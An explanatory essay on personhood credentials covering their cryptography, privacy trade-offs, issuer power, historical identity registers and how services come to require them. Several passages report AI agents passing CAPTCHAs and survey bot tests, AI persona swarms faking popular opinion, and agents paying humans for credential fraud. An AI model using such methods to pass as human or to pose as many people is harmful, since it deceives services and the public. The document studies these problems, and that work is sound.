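# Personhood credentials and the power of those who issue them

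## What personhood credentials are and why their issuers might gain power

A personhood credential lets someone show a website or app that they are a real person, and a different person from its other users, without revealing who they are. An issuer, which may be a government, a company or a community, checks the person and gives them a digital credential to keep on a phone or computer. The name and definition come from *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024). Its thirty-two authors came from OpenAI, Microsoft, several universities and groups that build digital identity systems. They expected AI to make the older ways of telling people from software unreliable, and two years later much of that has happened.

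### How AI wore down the older checks

Many online services rely on most accounts belonging to different people. A forum gives each member one vote, for example, and a shop gives each customer one free trial. Computer scientists call it a Sybil attack when one party poses as many, and such attacks are older than modern AI. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked for public comment on repealing its net neutrality rules and, according to Adler and colleagues, received nearly 18 million comments from bots. But convincing fakes used to need people to write the messages and run the accounts, which limited both their number and their quality.

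Language models remove most of that cost. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had participants chat with a human and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then pick the human. When the machine was GPT-4.5, told to adopt a humanlike persona, participants picked it as the human 73% of the time. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a test in Finnish, which the researchers had expected to make imitation harder. Judges got 17 of 36 final verdicts right, about as many as they would have by guessing.

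Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that a single operator might run thousands of AI personas, vary their tone, and make a view look far more popular than it is. According to *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), the components are already emerging, but fully autonomous swarms are "not yet proven to be widely deployed".

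The best-known way to keep out bots is the CAPTCHA, a puzzle that people can solve but programs once could not. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models on ten kinds of CAPTCHA. On clean pages the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 90%, the runner-up 74%, and the weakest three about 20% or less. Performance dropped when the researchers cluttered the page, or when they checked how the agent had moved and clicked as well as its answer. So CAPTCHAs still stop some agents, but an attacker can choose the best model, or skip AI and pay human workers a fraction of a cent per puzzle.

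Phone numbers are hardly a better barrier. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, published in December 2025, puts the average price of getting a fake account past a text-message check at $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $4.93 in Japan. The researchers attribute the high Japanese price to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules.

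Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026), however, found in *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* that agents scored as well as people on two kinds of CAPTCHA but could still be identified by the order in which they clicked. Across all the tasks where scores matched, a classifier that used such behavioral traces scored 0.88, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Three of the four authors work for a human-verification company. But in their own follow-up, a model trained on millions of human choices fooled a similar classifier in 44% of runs, compared with at most 20% for ordinary commercial agents.

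Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, put tests for detecting AI agents in a survey and ran it on seven platforms. Between 6% and 41% of respondents failed at least one test, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people the researchers watched in person. One agent, whose builder knew the tests in advance, passed every test it tried to beat. Each run cost $6.23, while the survey paid $1. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, call that gap "not very reassuring" because the price of running agents has fallen so fast.

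Even a perfect bot detector would not stop one person from solving fifty CAPTCHAs and opening fifty accounts. A service that wants to limit each person to one vote, or to keep out someone it has banned, needs to verify that different accounts belong to different people, which no puzzle can establish.

### Two requirements

Adler and colleagues based their proposal on two limits they judged AI to have: it cannot pass as a person offline, and it cannot forge strong cryptography. The issuer relies on the first limit when enrolling someone, and later uses of the credential rely on the second. Under their definition, a scheme must meet two requirements to count as a personhood credential.

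Under the credential limit, an issuer gives each person at most one credential, so it needs an effective way to tell whether an applicant already has one. It also has to make credentials expire, or periodically check that the original holder still controls them, so that stolen and sold credentials stop being useful. The limit applies per issuer, so someone who qualifies with three issuers can hold three credentials.

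The other is unlinkable pseudonymity. The holder appears under a different name at each service, and nobody can connect those names, even if the issuer and the services pool their records. Each service learns that the holder has a valid credential and, if the holder consents, that nobody has used it there before. The issuer learns nothing when the holder uses the credential. It also keeps as little information as possible about who enrolled.

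The limit on credentials and unlinkability are in tension, because an issuer has to examine people closely to enforce the limit and then discard most of what it learned. *BioBind* (2026) notes that the two are separate properties in a formal framework for personhood. A throwaway email address is hard to link to its owner's other accounts but sets no limit. Estonia's national ID card is roughly the reverse, since it sets a limit but ties each action to a particular citizen, because people use it to sign contracts.

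Suppose a town runs an online forum where residents argue over a new bus route and then vote. The town wants to allow one vote per person without knowing who voted for what. Ines applies to the tax office, which confirms that nobody has yet claimed a credential against her tax number and grants her one. The tax office is the issuer, Ines is the holder, and the forum is the service. The tax register is the root of trust, the evidence the issuer relies on to decide that she is a distinct person. Other issuers might rely on an iris scan, or on people who already hold credentials to vouch for her. When Ines joins the forum, her phone computes a number from her credential and the forum's name. The forum will recognise that number if she tries to join twice, but can learn nothing else from it. The same check limits a neighbour who had planned to swing the vote with four hundred accounts to one.

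The credential doesn't reveal Ines's legal identity or age to the forum, although the same family of cryptographic tools can prove that someone is over 18. An age check also has a different purpose, because it sorts people into groups and doesn't need to count them. Citizenship matters only if an issuer requires it. A tax office might enrol foreign residents, and a private issuer might accept anyone in the world.

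Lawyers and philosophers also use "personhood" for the status of beings that can hold rights or duties or have full moral status, and some ask whether AI systems might qualify. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), for instance, treats personhood as a bundle of obligations that society confers and could separate to create new statuses for AIs. Adler and colleagues use "person" to mean a human being and take no position on that debate.

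A credential also does not show that a human is using the account. Ines could hand her forum account to an AI agent or rent it to her neighbour. *Clear Human Web* (2026) describes a European design in which a person vouches for each program that visits a site, and acknowledges this limitation. The design caps how many identities one person can lend out but does not try to establish who or what is using them.

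### Where the idea came from

Cryptographers proposed anonymous credentials in the 1980s as a way to prove a single statement about oneself and reveal nothing more. In 2002 John Douceur, who studied peer-to-peer networks, described the Sybil attack, in which one participant poses as many. In 2008 Bryan Ford and Jacob Strauss suggested preventing this without identity papers by holding "pseudonym parties", events that take place at the same time in different places so that nobody can attend more than one.

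Blockchain developers then took up the problem, because giving each human one vote on an open network requires a count of the humans on it. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, listed a "unique identity system" among the field's unsolved problems in 2014, and a 2017 paper by Maria Borge and colleagues introduced the term "proof of personhood". Several projects followed, most of which stayed small. Proof of Humanity had roughly 17,000 members in 2022, while Worldcoin, which scans irises, announced six million sign-ups by July 2024.

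These projects often existed to hand out a cryptocurrency or voting rights within an online community, and many wanted a single register for the whole world. Adler and colleagues chose a broader term to cover schemes that are local, run by a state, or free of biometrics. They also had much larger uses in mind, in social media, dating sites, public consultations and perhaps claims for government benefits. Someone whom a blockchain community turned away in 2017 lost a vote in a voluntary group. Being refused a credential would matter more if these other services started to ask for one.

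### What an issuer could do

Suppose the tax office refuses Ines a personhood credential. She cannot vote on the bus route, and the forum cannot help her because it relies on the tax office to decide who is a person. Does a system that decides who counts as human online give the people who run it new power?

Platforms already ban users, and states already cancel passports, but a banned user can usually open another account, and a person without a passport can still post under an invented name. A required credential would remove both options. The refusal would shut Ines out of every service that asked for that credential, and the credential limit, which exists to stop people from coming back under a new name, would stop her as well.

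Adler and colleagues imagine a system in which anyone could collect unlimited credentials. No issuer could control the supply, but the credentials would be nearly useless against Sybil attacks. Scarcity makes a credential worth asking for, but it also means that people are harmed when they are refused one. It is hard to see how a design could keep the full benefit of scarcity without any of this harm.

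Unlinkable pseudonymity limits this power. An issuer that honours it cannot see what Ines does with her credential, so it cannot look up what she wrote on the forum and cut her off for it. It can still shut her out for a reason it learned elsewhere, and governments often have such reasons. But a refusal does her little harm if services keep the credential optional or if older checks still work tolerably well. As AI gets better at passing for human, those checks become less reliable, and the issuer's power grows whatever it intends.

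The most basic source of power is the rule on who may apply. The design in *Clear Human Web* excludes residents of countries outside the scheme and anyone without a personal device that can run the required digital wallet. People who are eligible may still fail to enrol because they lack a document or a machine misreads them. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that around 850 million people have no official identity document. Others will choose not to enrol, and Tchernichovski and Jacoby expect undocumented workers, political minorities and "anyone with reason to avoid a registry" to be among the most likely to decline biometric checks.

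Issuers can also revoke a credential or decline to renew it. *Clear Human Web* acknowledges that its design gives the state "a lever that no platform has", because it relies on a state identity record. If the state revokes that record, the holder gets no more tokens after the current period ends. This limitation remains even in the best version of the design the authors can envisage.

An issuer could also do the opposite and issue credentials for people who do not exist. Adler and colleagues warn that issuers may know of weaknesses in their own systems and exploit them to issue fraudulent credentials. An issuer that a forum relies on to verify its users could fill the forum with fake accounts, which would carry the same mark of authenticity as Ines's account.

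The remaining source of power is the ability to decide which credentials count, which issuers share with others. A large platform can decide which issuers to accept, and an issuer may be able to decide which services can check its credentials. A credential gives its issuer very little bargaining power if no important service recognises it.

Adler and colleagues concede much of this, naming the possible concentration of power "in a small number of institutions" as a significant challenge. They mean large services as well as issuers. They expect the problem to be worst where the issuer is not an elected government answerable to its citizens, or where influential services face little regulation. They add that issuers and services might make choices for private gain, and that a hostile government might suppress dissent by limiting who can get a credential. If there is only one issuer, they write,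 people who object to its methods can only accept them or go without a credential.

The paper's proposed remedies include audits, published code, democratic oversight and, above all, several issuers, so that a person who is rejected by one or dislikes it can go to another. The paper describes its whole discussion of risks as a preliminary outline, and it doesn't show that any of these safeguards would stop an issuer determined to get around it.

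They still favor going ahead because they think the alternative would be worse. Institutions swamped by AI accounts may demand legal identification for everything, creating a record that ties each person's name to all they do online. An issuer that cannot track its credential holders seems modest by comparison. This is a fair argument about surveillance, but it is a weaker answer to the worry about exclusion, since a system that cannot track what Ines does can still keep her out.

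The paper endorses no particular system. Its authors disagreed about whether to build on government documents, biometrics or vouching, and whether to enrol people worldwide or in one region. They thank an employee of Tools for Humanity, the company behind Worldcoin's technology, for explaining in detail how such systems work. They disclose in a footnote that Sam Altman co-founded that company and runs OpenAI, where three of the authors worked.

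## How a credential is issued and shown, and what each party can learn

Two main methods keep the tax office from learning what Ines does with her credential. In one, the office publishes a list of keys and Ines proves that one of them is hers. In the other, she collects anonymous tokens in advance and uses them as needed.

### Enrolment and storage

The tax office first has to decide what counts as evidence. Adler and colleagues point out that a photo of an identity card is easy to fake, while many passports carry a chip whose data the state has signed, so software can check it. Ines doesn't have to appear in person, because she already did so to get her passport. The office also has to decide how to handle cases such as a person with two tax numbers, and no later step corrects a mistake in either decision.

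Once the office accepts her, Ines's phone generates a secret number and a matching public key. It sends only the public key, which the office adds to a published list. The office also marks her tax number as used, which it can do without recording which key belongs to which tax number. But if the office marks the tax number at 10:02 and a new key appears at 10:02, anyone who sees both records can match them, so the office would do better to publish new keys in batches.

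The secret stays on Ines's phone. If she loses the phone and the office kept no record of which key is hers, the office can't remove that key from the list. It can make her wait until the whole list expires, or give her a second key and accept that a thief may be using the first. Adler and colleagues suggest backup codes, or a validity period short enough to make waiting tolerable. IPTF, an Ethereum group that works on privacy, wants recovery to work without the issuer. Ines would split her secret among several devices or friends, and enough of them together could restore it. The group adds that nobody should be able to force these helpers to reveal whom they are protecting, though this is hard to guarantee.

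### Proving that a key is on the list

When Ines joins the forum, her phone has to prove that she holds the secret for one of the listed keys without revealing anything else. Cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge proof. Several kinds would work, and one textbook version goes as follows.

Let g be a fixed public number, in a kind of arithmetic where raising g to a power is easy but recovering the power from the result is impractical. Ines's secret is s and her public key is P = gˢ. Her phone picks a fresh random number r and sends t = gʳ. The forum replies with a random challenge c. The phone sends back z = r + cs, and the forum checks that gᶻ = t × Pᶜ. Someone who doesn't know s can prepare a t and z that pass for one guessed value of c, but the forum will almost certainly pick a different value. The forum learns nothing about s from the exchange, because it could have made up the whole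 exchange on its own by choosing c and z first and then calculating a t that fits them.

This exchange would still reveal which key is Ines's, so her phone runs it for every key on the list at once. For every key except her own, it picks the challenge and answer first and calculates a t to fit. The forum then sends one overall challenge, and the individual challenges have to add up to it. That fixes the challenge for Ines's own key, which her phone can answer only because it knows s. The forum sees that all the equations hold but can't tell which one required s.

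This would be slow with millions of keys, so practical systems condense the list into a tree of hashes, which are short fingerprints of data. A path of twenty steps up the tree connects any of a million keys to a single published number, and the phone proves that it holds a key with such a path.

Ines could still join four hundred times, because every proof looks new. To prevent this, her phone also converts the forum's name into a number h and sends N = hˢ, called the nullifier. The proof also shows that N comes from the same secret s as her key. Ines produces the same N each time she returns to the forum. At a dating site, both h and N are different, and nobody without s can link the two nullifiers. Adler and colleagues trace the idea to electronic cash, where similar numbers stopped people from spending a coin twice.

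The forum's operators decide how many accounts to allow per nullifier. They also choose the name used to calculate the nullifier. A company with ten websites could use the same name for all of them and track Ines across all ten. Her phone can prevent this only if it requires a separate name for each web address.

Suppose the office clears the list every year and checks everyone again. If Ines's phone makes a new secret at renewal, her nullifiers change, and she will appear to the forum as a newcomer even if it banned her in December. If she keeps the old secret, the ban still works, but all her posts on the forum remain linked under the same nullifier.

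### Tokens from an EU identity wallet

European Union law requires every member state to offer a free digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet holds what the law calls person identification data (PID), a record signed by the state and unique within that country. Ines could show this record to the forum directly, but the forum could then recognise the signature next time. Any site that asked for the record would also have to register with the authorities. *Clear Human Web*, by the independent researcher Lorenzo Porcelli, avoids both problems by putting one registered issuer between the wallets and the websites.

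Ines's browser requests a refill from this issuer. The issuer requests the PID from her wallet, without her name or any other attribute, along with a pseudonym that the wallet creates for this issuer alone. It checks that the state signed the record and hasn't revoked it, and notes how many refills the pseudonym has received. Then it signs a fixed number of tokens, k, without seeing them.

An issuer can sign a token without seeing it by using RSA, a signature method based on a number n that is the product of two secret primes. In a small example, n is 33, the public exponent is 3, the secret exponent is 7, and each result is reduced to its remainder after division by 33. Ines's browser picks 4 as its token and 2 as a random blinding number, and sends the issuer 4 × 2³ = 32. The issuer raises 32 to the seventh power, which leaves a remainder of 32, and sends that back. The browser divides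 it by the blinding number to get the signature, 16. Anyone can check the signature with the public exponent, because 16³ is 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4, the token. Ines now has a valid signature on her token, and the issuer has seen neither the token nor the signature.

If the browser had picked 7 as its blinding number, the issuer would have seen 19 instead of 32. Some blinding number would connect any number the issuer sees to any token shown later, so the issuer can't work out which token it signed for whom, however much computing power it has. Real systems use a far larger n and scramble the value before signing it.

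When Ines visits a site, the site asks for a token and lists the issuers it accepts. Her browser sends a token from one of them. The site checks the signature with the issuer's public key, checks that nobody has already used the token there, and opens a session. Neither the wallet nor the issuer takes part. The issuer replaces its signing key at the end of each epoch, so unused tokens expire and Ines has to present her wallet again to get a new batch.

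Each token is good for one session, so in one epoch Ines can appear to a site as several separate visitors, up to the sum of k over all the issuers it accepts. With two issuers that each allow 50 tokens, she could appear as 100 visitors. A low k would prevent this, but tokens today also limit how many sites she can visit, so Porcelli expects issuers to set k well above what reading needs. The scheme therefore suits a newspaper that wants to keep out undeclared bots, but it can't give the bus-route forum one vote per person, because the forum can't recognise a returning visitor. Porcelli eventually wants a pseudonym for each site and epoch, which would work much like a nullifier, but wallets can't yet produce one.

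The limit itself also has a gap, because current wallet specifications let a user hold several pseudonyms with the same issuer, or delete one and create another. Ines could present her PID again under a new pseudonym and collect another k tokens. The issuer could count PIDs instead, but only by relying on the recognisable signature that the design is meant to avoid. Until wallets change, this version doesn't enforce the credential limit that Adler and colleagues require.

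Porcelli names five settings. The issuer chooses k, and each site chooses how long a session lasts and how fast a visitor may load pages. Somebody must also set the length of the epoch and maintain the list of issuers, deciding who joins it and how quickly to remove a dishonest one. Porcelli leaves open whether the EU, each country or each site should keep that list.

### What each party learns

**The service.** With the key list, the forum receives the same number each time Ines posts, so it can link all her posts. If she keeps mentioning the same bus stop and her night shifts, her neighbours may work out who she is. With tokens, a site receives a random value, a signature and the issuer's name, and nothing in the tokens links one of her visits to another. Where issuers are national, the issuer's name reveals her country, and researchers are working on ways to hide it.

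A dishonest site could take the token Ines has just given it and use it to enter another site that accepts the same issuer. The dishonest site would learn nothing about her, but it would use up part of her allowance at the other site. Her browser can prevent this by getting a token that works only on one site when she visits it, but the issuer then sees a refill at that moment.

**Services that pool their records** find no match between Ines's nullifiers or between her tokens. They may well match her network address, browser settings or email address, as they can today, and Adler and colleagues concede that personhood credentials don't prevent this kind of tracking. If her browser used one token at several sites, the services could also link those visits.

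In the token scheme, the issuer sees Ines's wallet record, which it can recognise from one refill to the next, and the time of each refill. If it shares records with a site, it still can't recognise her token, but it can compare refill times with visit times. If 40,000 people refilled during the epoch, a token used a week later could belong to any of them. But if Ines refilled at 21:03, nobody else did so that minute, and a visitor arrived at the site at 21:04, she is the obvious candidate. This is why the browser normally collects tokens well before it needs them.

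The issuer could also sign Ines's tokens with a key it uses for nobody else. The tokens would still look random, but only that key would verify them, so a site that reported which key had worked would identify her. To prevent this, her browser accepts only signatures made with the key the issuer has published for everyone in that epoch. A valid token then shows only that its owner is one of the people who refilled under that key.

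This works only if everyone sees the same published key. Whoever maintains the issuer list could send Ines a doctored copy, and the attack would work again. The key-list construction has the same weakness, because an office could show her a special list on which every key but hers is fake. Outsiders need to be able to compare copies, and someone has to actually compare them.

The EU's age-verification system is open to an attack that blind signing rules out. Its provider issues proofs of age in batches and sees each proof before handing it over, so a malicious provider could plant traceable values in them.

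**The state**, which supplies the PID, sees neither refills nor visits, provided the issuer checks for revoked records by downloading the whole list rather than asking about Ines. If the state also runs the issuer, or obtains its records, it learns who holds tokens and how often they refill, but not where they use them. Adler and colleagues warn that a government might compel services to hand over their records. A forum's records would give the state nullifiers and posts, which it couldn't trace to Ines without her secret unless the posts revealed who she was.

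**A network observer**, such as an internet provider, can't read the encrypted tokens, but it sees which addresses contact an issuer and which sites they then visit. Only a tool that hides network addresses, such as Tor, prevents this.

### Can AI break the cryptography or pass as a person offline?

All of this depends on the two limits that Adler and colleagues attributed to AI in 2024. On cryptography, they noted that neither humans nor AI systems could efficiently solve problems such as factoring very large numbers. AI systems have since made progress on the mathematics behind several kinds of cryptography.

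In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, working largely alone for about 60 hours, found a weakness in HAWK, a proposed signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that the work needed to recover a secret key from the smallest test version fell from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸. HAWK's designers then withdrew it, although it had survived two years of expert review.

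The November results applied only to an old key size of RSA, the method behind Porcelli's tokens. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that the agents worked with cryptographers and found ways to forge signatures and factor 1,024-bit keys with less computation. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, reports that one forgery takes four billion queries and puts the saving in computation at a factor of 3.5. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remained secure. Porcelli adopts the Privacy Pass standard, which sets 2,048 bits for its blind RSA tokens, so these attacks don't work on them.

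The technical profile for EU wallets requires support for signatures on P-256, a 256-bit elliptic curve. Elliptic-curve keys can be much shorter than RSA keys of the same strength. The key-list construction has no single standard size, but Semaphore, an open-source system that early versions of World ID used, relies on a 254-bit curve.

On 3 December Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that from 15 March 2027 the browser will stop trusting certificate authorities that sign with P-256 keys. Martin (2026) observes in *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of 'break' circulate* that Google didn't explain why it singled out that curve. Two days later OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They described no immediate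 threat to the public and didn't name the algorithms.

Tangermann (2026), in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*, reported that Germany's cybersecurity agency was reviewing claims of a break in 2,048-bit RSA, but no evidence of one has appeared. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thinks "cracked" is the wrong word given what is known so far. So the limit still seems to hold for the key sizes in use, but it now looks temporary.

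A break in the underlying cryptography would do more harm to the textbook key list than to the blinded tokens. Someone who broke an issuer's RSA key could forge tokens until the issuer replaced the key, and someone who broke the state's signature on the PID could enrol invented people. But Ines's old tokens would stay private, because blinding doesn't depend on RSA being hard to break. With the textbook key list, anyone who could work back from gˢ to s could calculate the nullifier for every listed key at every service and connect years of old accounts. Systems that publish only a hash of each key avoid this particular exposure.

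Issuers can conveniently switch signature methods when they make a regular key change, but they need a suitable replacement. The US standards agency NIST has published signature standards designed to resist quantum computers, and OpenAI and Anthropic report that their findings don't affect those standards. But the standards cover ordinary signatures, not blind ones, so an issuer can't simply swap one in. Mowshowitz also quotes Anthropic as saying that its recent papers lower its long-term confidence in structured lattices, the mathematics behind two of the new standards.

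The offline limit has held up better, but only in the narrow sense that software can't go to a tax office in person, and it can still pay someone to go. *Clear Human Web* cites research on a marketplace where AI agents post paid tasks for humans, including credential fraud and getting around identity checks, at a median of $25. The limit also gives no protection when an issuer enrols people by selfie or video call, which AI can already fake. To benefit from the limit, an issuer has to require physical presence, or a document that once required it, and accept the cost and the loss of some applicants.

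### When someone makes Ines reveal her secret

The guarantees above also assume that Ines keeps her secret, s, to herself. In *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* ("ZK" stands for zero-knowledge), Vitalik Buterin (2025) considers what happens when someone is forced to reveal such a secret. A border officer who has s can calculate Ines's nullifier for the forum, the dating site and anywhere else, and look up every account. Buterin cites US demands to see visa applicants' social media, and adds that an employer could ask for the same thing.

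Officers already search phones, but the credential limit makes the demand harder to evade. Today Ines can keep two forum accounts and show the officer the harmless one. If the forum allows one account per person, she has no second account, and the officer can check the one she shows against her credential. Buterin argues more broadly that pseudonymity in practice depends on being able to have several accounts, and that a strict limit of one takes this away even when the proofs reveal nothing.

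Buterin suggests a partial technical fix in which the phone and the service calculate the service-specific number together, so an officer with only the phone couldn't calculate it. But the officer could still pressure the service, and the service would have to keep a server running to take part.

Porcelli's tokens are less exposed. Once Ines's browser has spent a token and deleted it, her wallet contains nothing that an officer could match to the visit, although her browsing history might. No site can recognise her from a token, which protects her but also makes tokens useless for voting. To hold Ines to one account, a service needs a number that stays the same for her, and anyone who has her secret can recalculate that number. Destroying the secret at the end of each epoch would at least limit a search to the current epoch, but bans would also lapse when the epoch ended.

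The replies to Buterin have mostly built on his argument. In *ZK Won't Save Us*, McMullen, who co-founded an identity company and so has a stake in the question, agrees that encryption can't remove coercion and wants people to have several kinds of identity. IPTF develops a similar idea, in which a person might vote under one identity, do business under a second and post in a research forum under a third, each with a different source. IPTF concedes that weak evidence, such as an email address, is easy to fake at scale, while strong evidence, such as a passport, requires a cooperative government.

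Adler and colleagues recommend having several issuers. If Ines had a second credential from another issuer, she could hold it back, as long as the officer didn't know about it and the forum accepted both, but she would also have a second vote. Buterin's objection is therefore strongest where one issuer serves nearly everyone and services limit each person to one account, which is also where the credential works best against fake accounts.

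### Registers that recorded dangerous attributes

Unlike earlier identity systems, a personhood credential carries no name, religion or ethnicity. Including those details had terrible results, though the source of the danger varied.

From the 1930s, Dutch municipalities kept a card on every resident that listed name, address and religion. After the German invasion in 1940, the occupiers kept the system and its officials. Jacob Lentz, who headed the inspectorate of population registers, designed an identity card that was very hard to forge and helped organise a separate registration of Jews in 1941. About three quarters of the roughly 140,000 Jews in the country died in the Holocaust. In March 1943, resistance fighters set fire to the Amsterdam registry because even a good forgery was of little use while the police could check it against the registry's records.

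French censuses, by contrast, had not asked about religion since the 1870s, so in the autumn of 1940 the authorities ordered Jews in the occupied zone to report to the police. Nearly 150,000 people did so in the Paris region. The police turned their answers into a card index and used it for mass arrests, including those of July 1942. René Carmille, who ran the national statistical service and died in Dachau, is widely credited with stalling a later attempt to identify Jews from census data.

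About a quarter of the Jews in France died, a far lower share than in the Netherlands. The registers explain only part of the gap, since France also had an unoccupied zone until late 1942 and more places to hide. In France, leaving an attribute out of the records slowed the persecutors and made them depend on people reporting themselves, but didn't stop them.

In Rwanda, the identity card itself put people in danger because it stated the holder's ethnicity. Belgian colonial officials introduced these cards in the 1930s, and Rwanda kept them after independence. During the 1994 genocide, militias at roadblocks demanded people's cards and killed those whose cards identified them as Tutsi. In many villages, the killers didn't need cards because they knew their victims. The government that took power afterwards removed ethnicity from the card.

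A credential without attributes removes the danger of the Rwandan roadblock, where showing a document sorted people into groups. It doesn't remove the Dutch danger, because the tax register behind Ines's credential still holds whatever the state chose to record, and the officials who run it may later obey a different government. It also wouldn't prevent a repeat of the French order to report. Having a credential can itself become an attribute. If an issuer enrols only citizens, a guard who asks for any valid credential learns who isn't a citizen, even though the credential lists nothing about its holder.

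## How services come to require a credential, and who decides which ones count

The tax office's refusal starts to matter to Ines when services require proof of personhood and accept it only from certain issuers. Services can adopt these requirements without anyone ordering them to.

### How an optional check becomes necessary

Adler and colleagues write that one benefit of credentials is that they help services spot deceptive accounts, which may lack one. But honest people may lack one too, and a service that treats a missing credential as a sign of deception will also suspect them.

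In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument for what economists call unravelling. Suppose buyers know that sellers can prove the quality of their goods for free. The seller with the best goods offers proof. Buyers then assume that the remaining sellers have average goods at best, so the best of those sellers gains by offering proof too. This continues until only the seller with the worst goods has no reason to offer proof, and buyers assume that anyone who doesn't offer it has the worst goods.

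Every forum account belongs to either a person or a bot, but people differ in how much they mind verifying. Suppose the bus-route forum has 900 people and 100 bots. Verifying takes time and travel and causes some unease, at a total cost per person spread evenly between €0 and €5. The forum delays posts from unverified accounts, and the delays grow as bots make up more of those accounts. Suppose the delays cost each unverified person €10 multiplied by the bots' share of unverified accounts. At first the share is 10% and the loss is €1, so the 180 people who can verify for less than €1 do so. Bots now make up 12% of the remaining 820 accounts, the loss rises to €1.22, and about 40 more people verify. The process soon stops at about 235 people, because everyone else would lose more by verifying than by accepting the delays.

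With 300 bots, the loss starts at €2.50 and 450 people verify. Bots then make up 40% of the unverified accounts, which raises the loss to €4 and the number of verified people to 720. That leaves 180 unverified people among 300 bots, so the loss rises to €6.25. This is more than verifying costs anyone, so everyone who can verify does. In this example, the forum changes from the first outcome to the second at about 155 bots.

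Suppose the issuer has refused 20 of the 900. Once everyone else has verified, the unverified group consists of those 20 and 300 bots. The forum could close every account in the group, and about 94% of them would be bots.

Real markets often stall before this point. Before US law required nutrition labels in 1994, every low-fat salad dressing in one set of supermarket data had a label, while many fattier ones didn't. The economist Alan Mathios found that the fattiest dressings lost sales once they had to carry labels, so shoppers had not fully realized that a missing label was a sign of high fat. A platform is less likely to make that mistake, because it can measure how often unverified accounts turn out to be bots.

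Not showing a credential is also no reason for suspicion when most people don't have one. According to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026), about 1.1 million North Americans had signed up for World ID, the identity tool of World (formerly Worldcoin). That is fewer than one person in 300, so a missing World ID is almost no evidence that an account there is fake. A missing credential would be more suspicious if nearly every adult could get one on a phone.

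The other condition is that services see enough bots to worry about. *Clear Human Web* cites an industry estimate that more than 53% of web traffic in 2025 was automated. The estimate measures traffic, and one program can request thousands of pages, so it doesn't show what share of accounts are fake.

### Laws, employers and AI agents

A law can require proof even without suspicion. *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026) reports that by January 2026, 25 US states had active laws requiring some websites, mainly pornographic ones, to check visitors' ages. The Supreme Court upheld the Texas law 6–3 in June 2025. *To Read This, Please Upload Photo ID* (Arroyo, 2026) describes laws in the United Kingdom, Europe and Australia that restrict children's social media accounts. Platforms have to check adults too in order to identify which users are children.

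Age-check laws offer the best evidence so far of how sites respond to a mandate, though an age check isn't a personhood credential. For *Papers, Please* (2026), Minocha, Sheridan and colleagues loaded the home pages of nearly 800,000 sites in August 2025, once each from Georgia, Texas and New York. Only New York had no such law. They detected an outside verification company on 1,650 sites from Georgia, 1,602 from Texas and 619 from New York. About 64% of the sites that had one in Georgia had none when visited from New York, so most asked for proof only where a law applied. Many sites didn't ask even there. The researchers detected checks on about 14% of sites that label themselves adults-only, though they would have missed any check that appeared after a login.

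In its summary, Georgia Tech's *Papers, Please* treats the New York sites as evidence that checks spread beyond the states that require them. The paper's figures support this only weakly. The most common company in New York was ID.me, which the researchers suspect sites were using to check identities for other purposes, and fewer than 100 of the New York sites were labeled as adult.

Employers can also require proof. The investment firms Bain Capital and VanEck are adopting World ID. Nusca (2026) reports in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* that financial firms will keep iris scanners in their offices to enrol employees. On Zoom, a company can decide which calls require a verified participant. An employee who refuses the scan could then be left out of those calls, even if hardly anyone outside the firm has a World ID.

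Without a law or an employer behind it, a new issuer struggles to get started. Services won't ask for a credential that few people hold, and until they do, few people will get it. Larkin and DiResta (2026), in *A Landscape Survey of Private Digital Credentials*, note that a wallet full of credentials is useful only if banks, employers and platforms accept the issuers. Their earlier survey of seven national digital ID systems found that people often signed up because essential services had come to require the ID. World instead gives new users some of its cryptocurrency, and Tinder users who verify get a badge and, for a limited time, five free "Boosts", which push a profile up the local rankings. If these rewards work, new holders attract services, which in turn attract more holders, and this favours whichever issuer gets ahead early.

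AI agents create a newer kind of demand for credentials. If Ines sends an agent to buy concert tickets, a puzzle can't help her prove that a person is behind it, because the visitor is software. The seller can't tell her agent from one of ten thousand that a tout controls. *Sam Altman deepens World's ties with Tinder, Zoom* (DL News) describes World's AgentKit, which lets verified people delegate their credentials to agents. The login company Okta plans a similar product, Human Principal, and World expects the two together to let services limit agent traffic per human. *Clear Human Web* describes another approach, in which the operator of an automated program signs its requests. The signature identifies the operator but doesn't show the seller whether a hundred requests come from a hundred customers or one. If agents become the normal way to book and buy things, Ines may need a credential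 even for services that would accept her without one if she came herself.

### The main systems in late 2026

None of the large systems fully matches the definition in Adler and colleagues, though one version of World ID comes close.

| System | Issuer | Is use voluntary? | Is it a personhood credential? |
|---|---|---|---|
| World ID | World, a private project | Yes by law, but services and employers can require it | The iris version comes close; the selfie version does not |
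| EU identity wallet | Each member state, or a body it authorises | Yes by law | No, but one could be built on it |
| EU age verification | Dedicated providers | Yes, but some sites must demand proof of age in some form | No, because it doesn't limit accounts per person |
| China's network number | The Ministry of Public Security | Officially yes, but giving a real identity often isn't | No, because the state can trace the holder |
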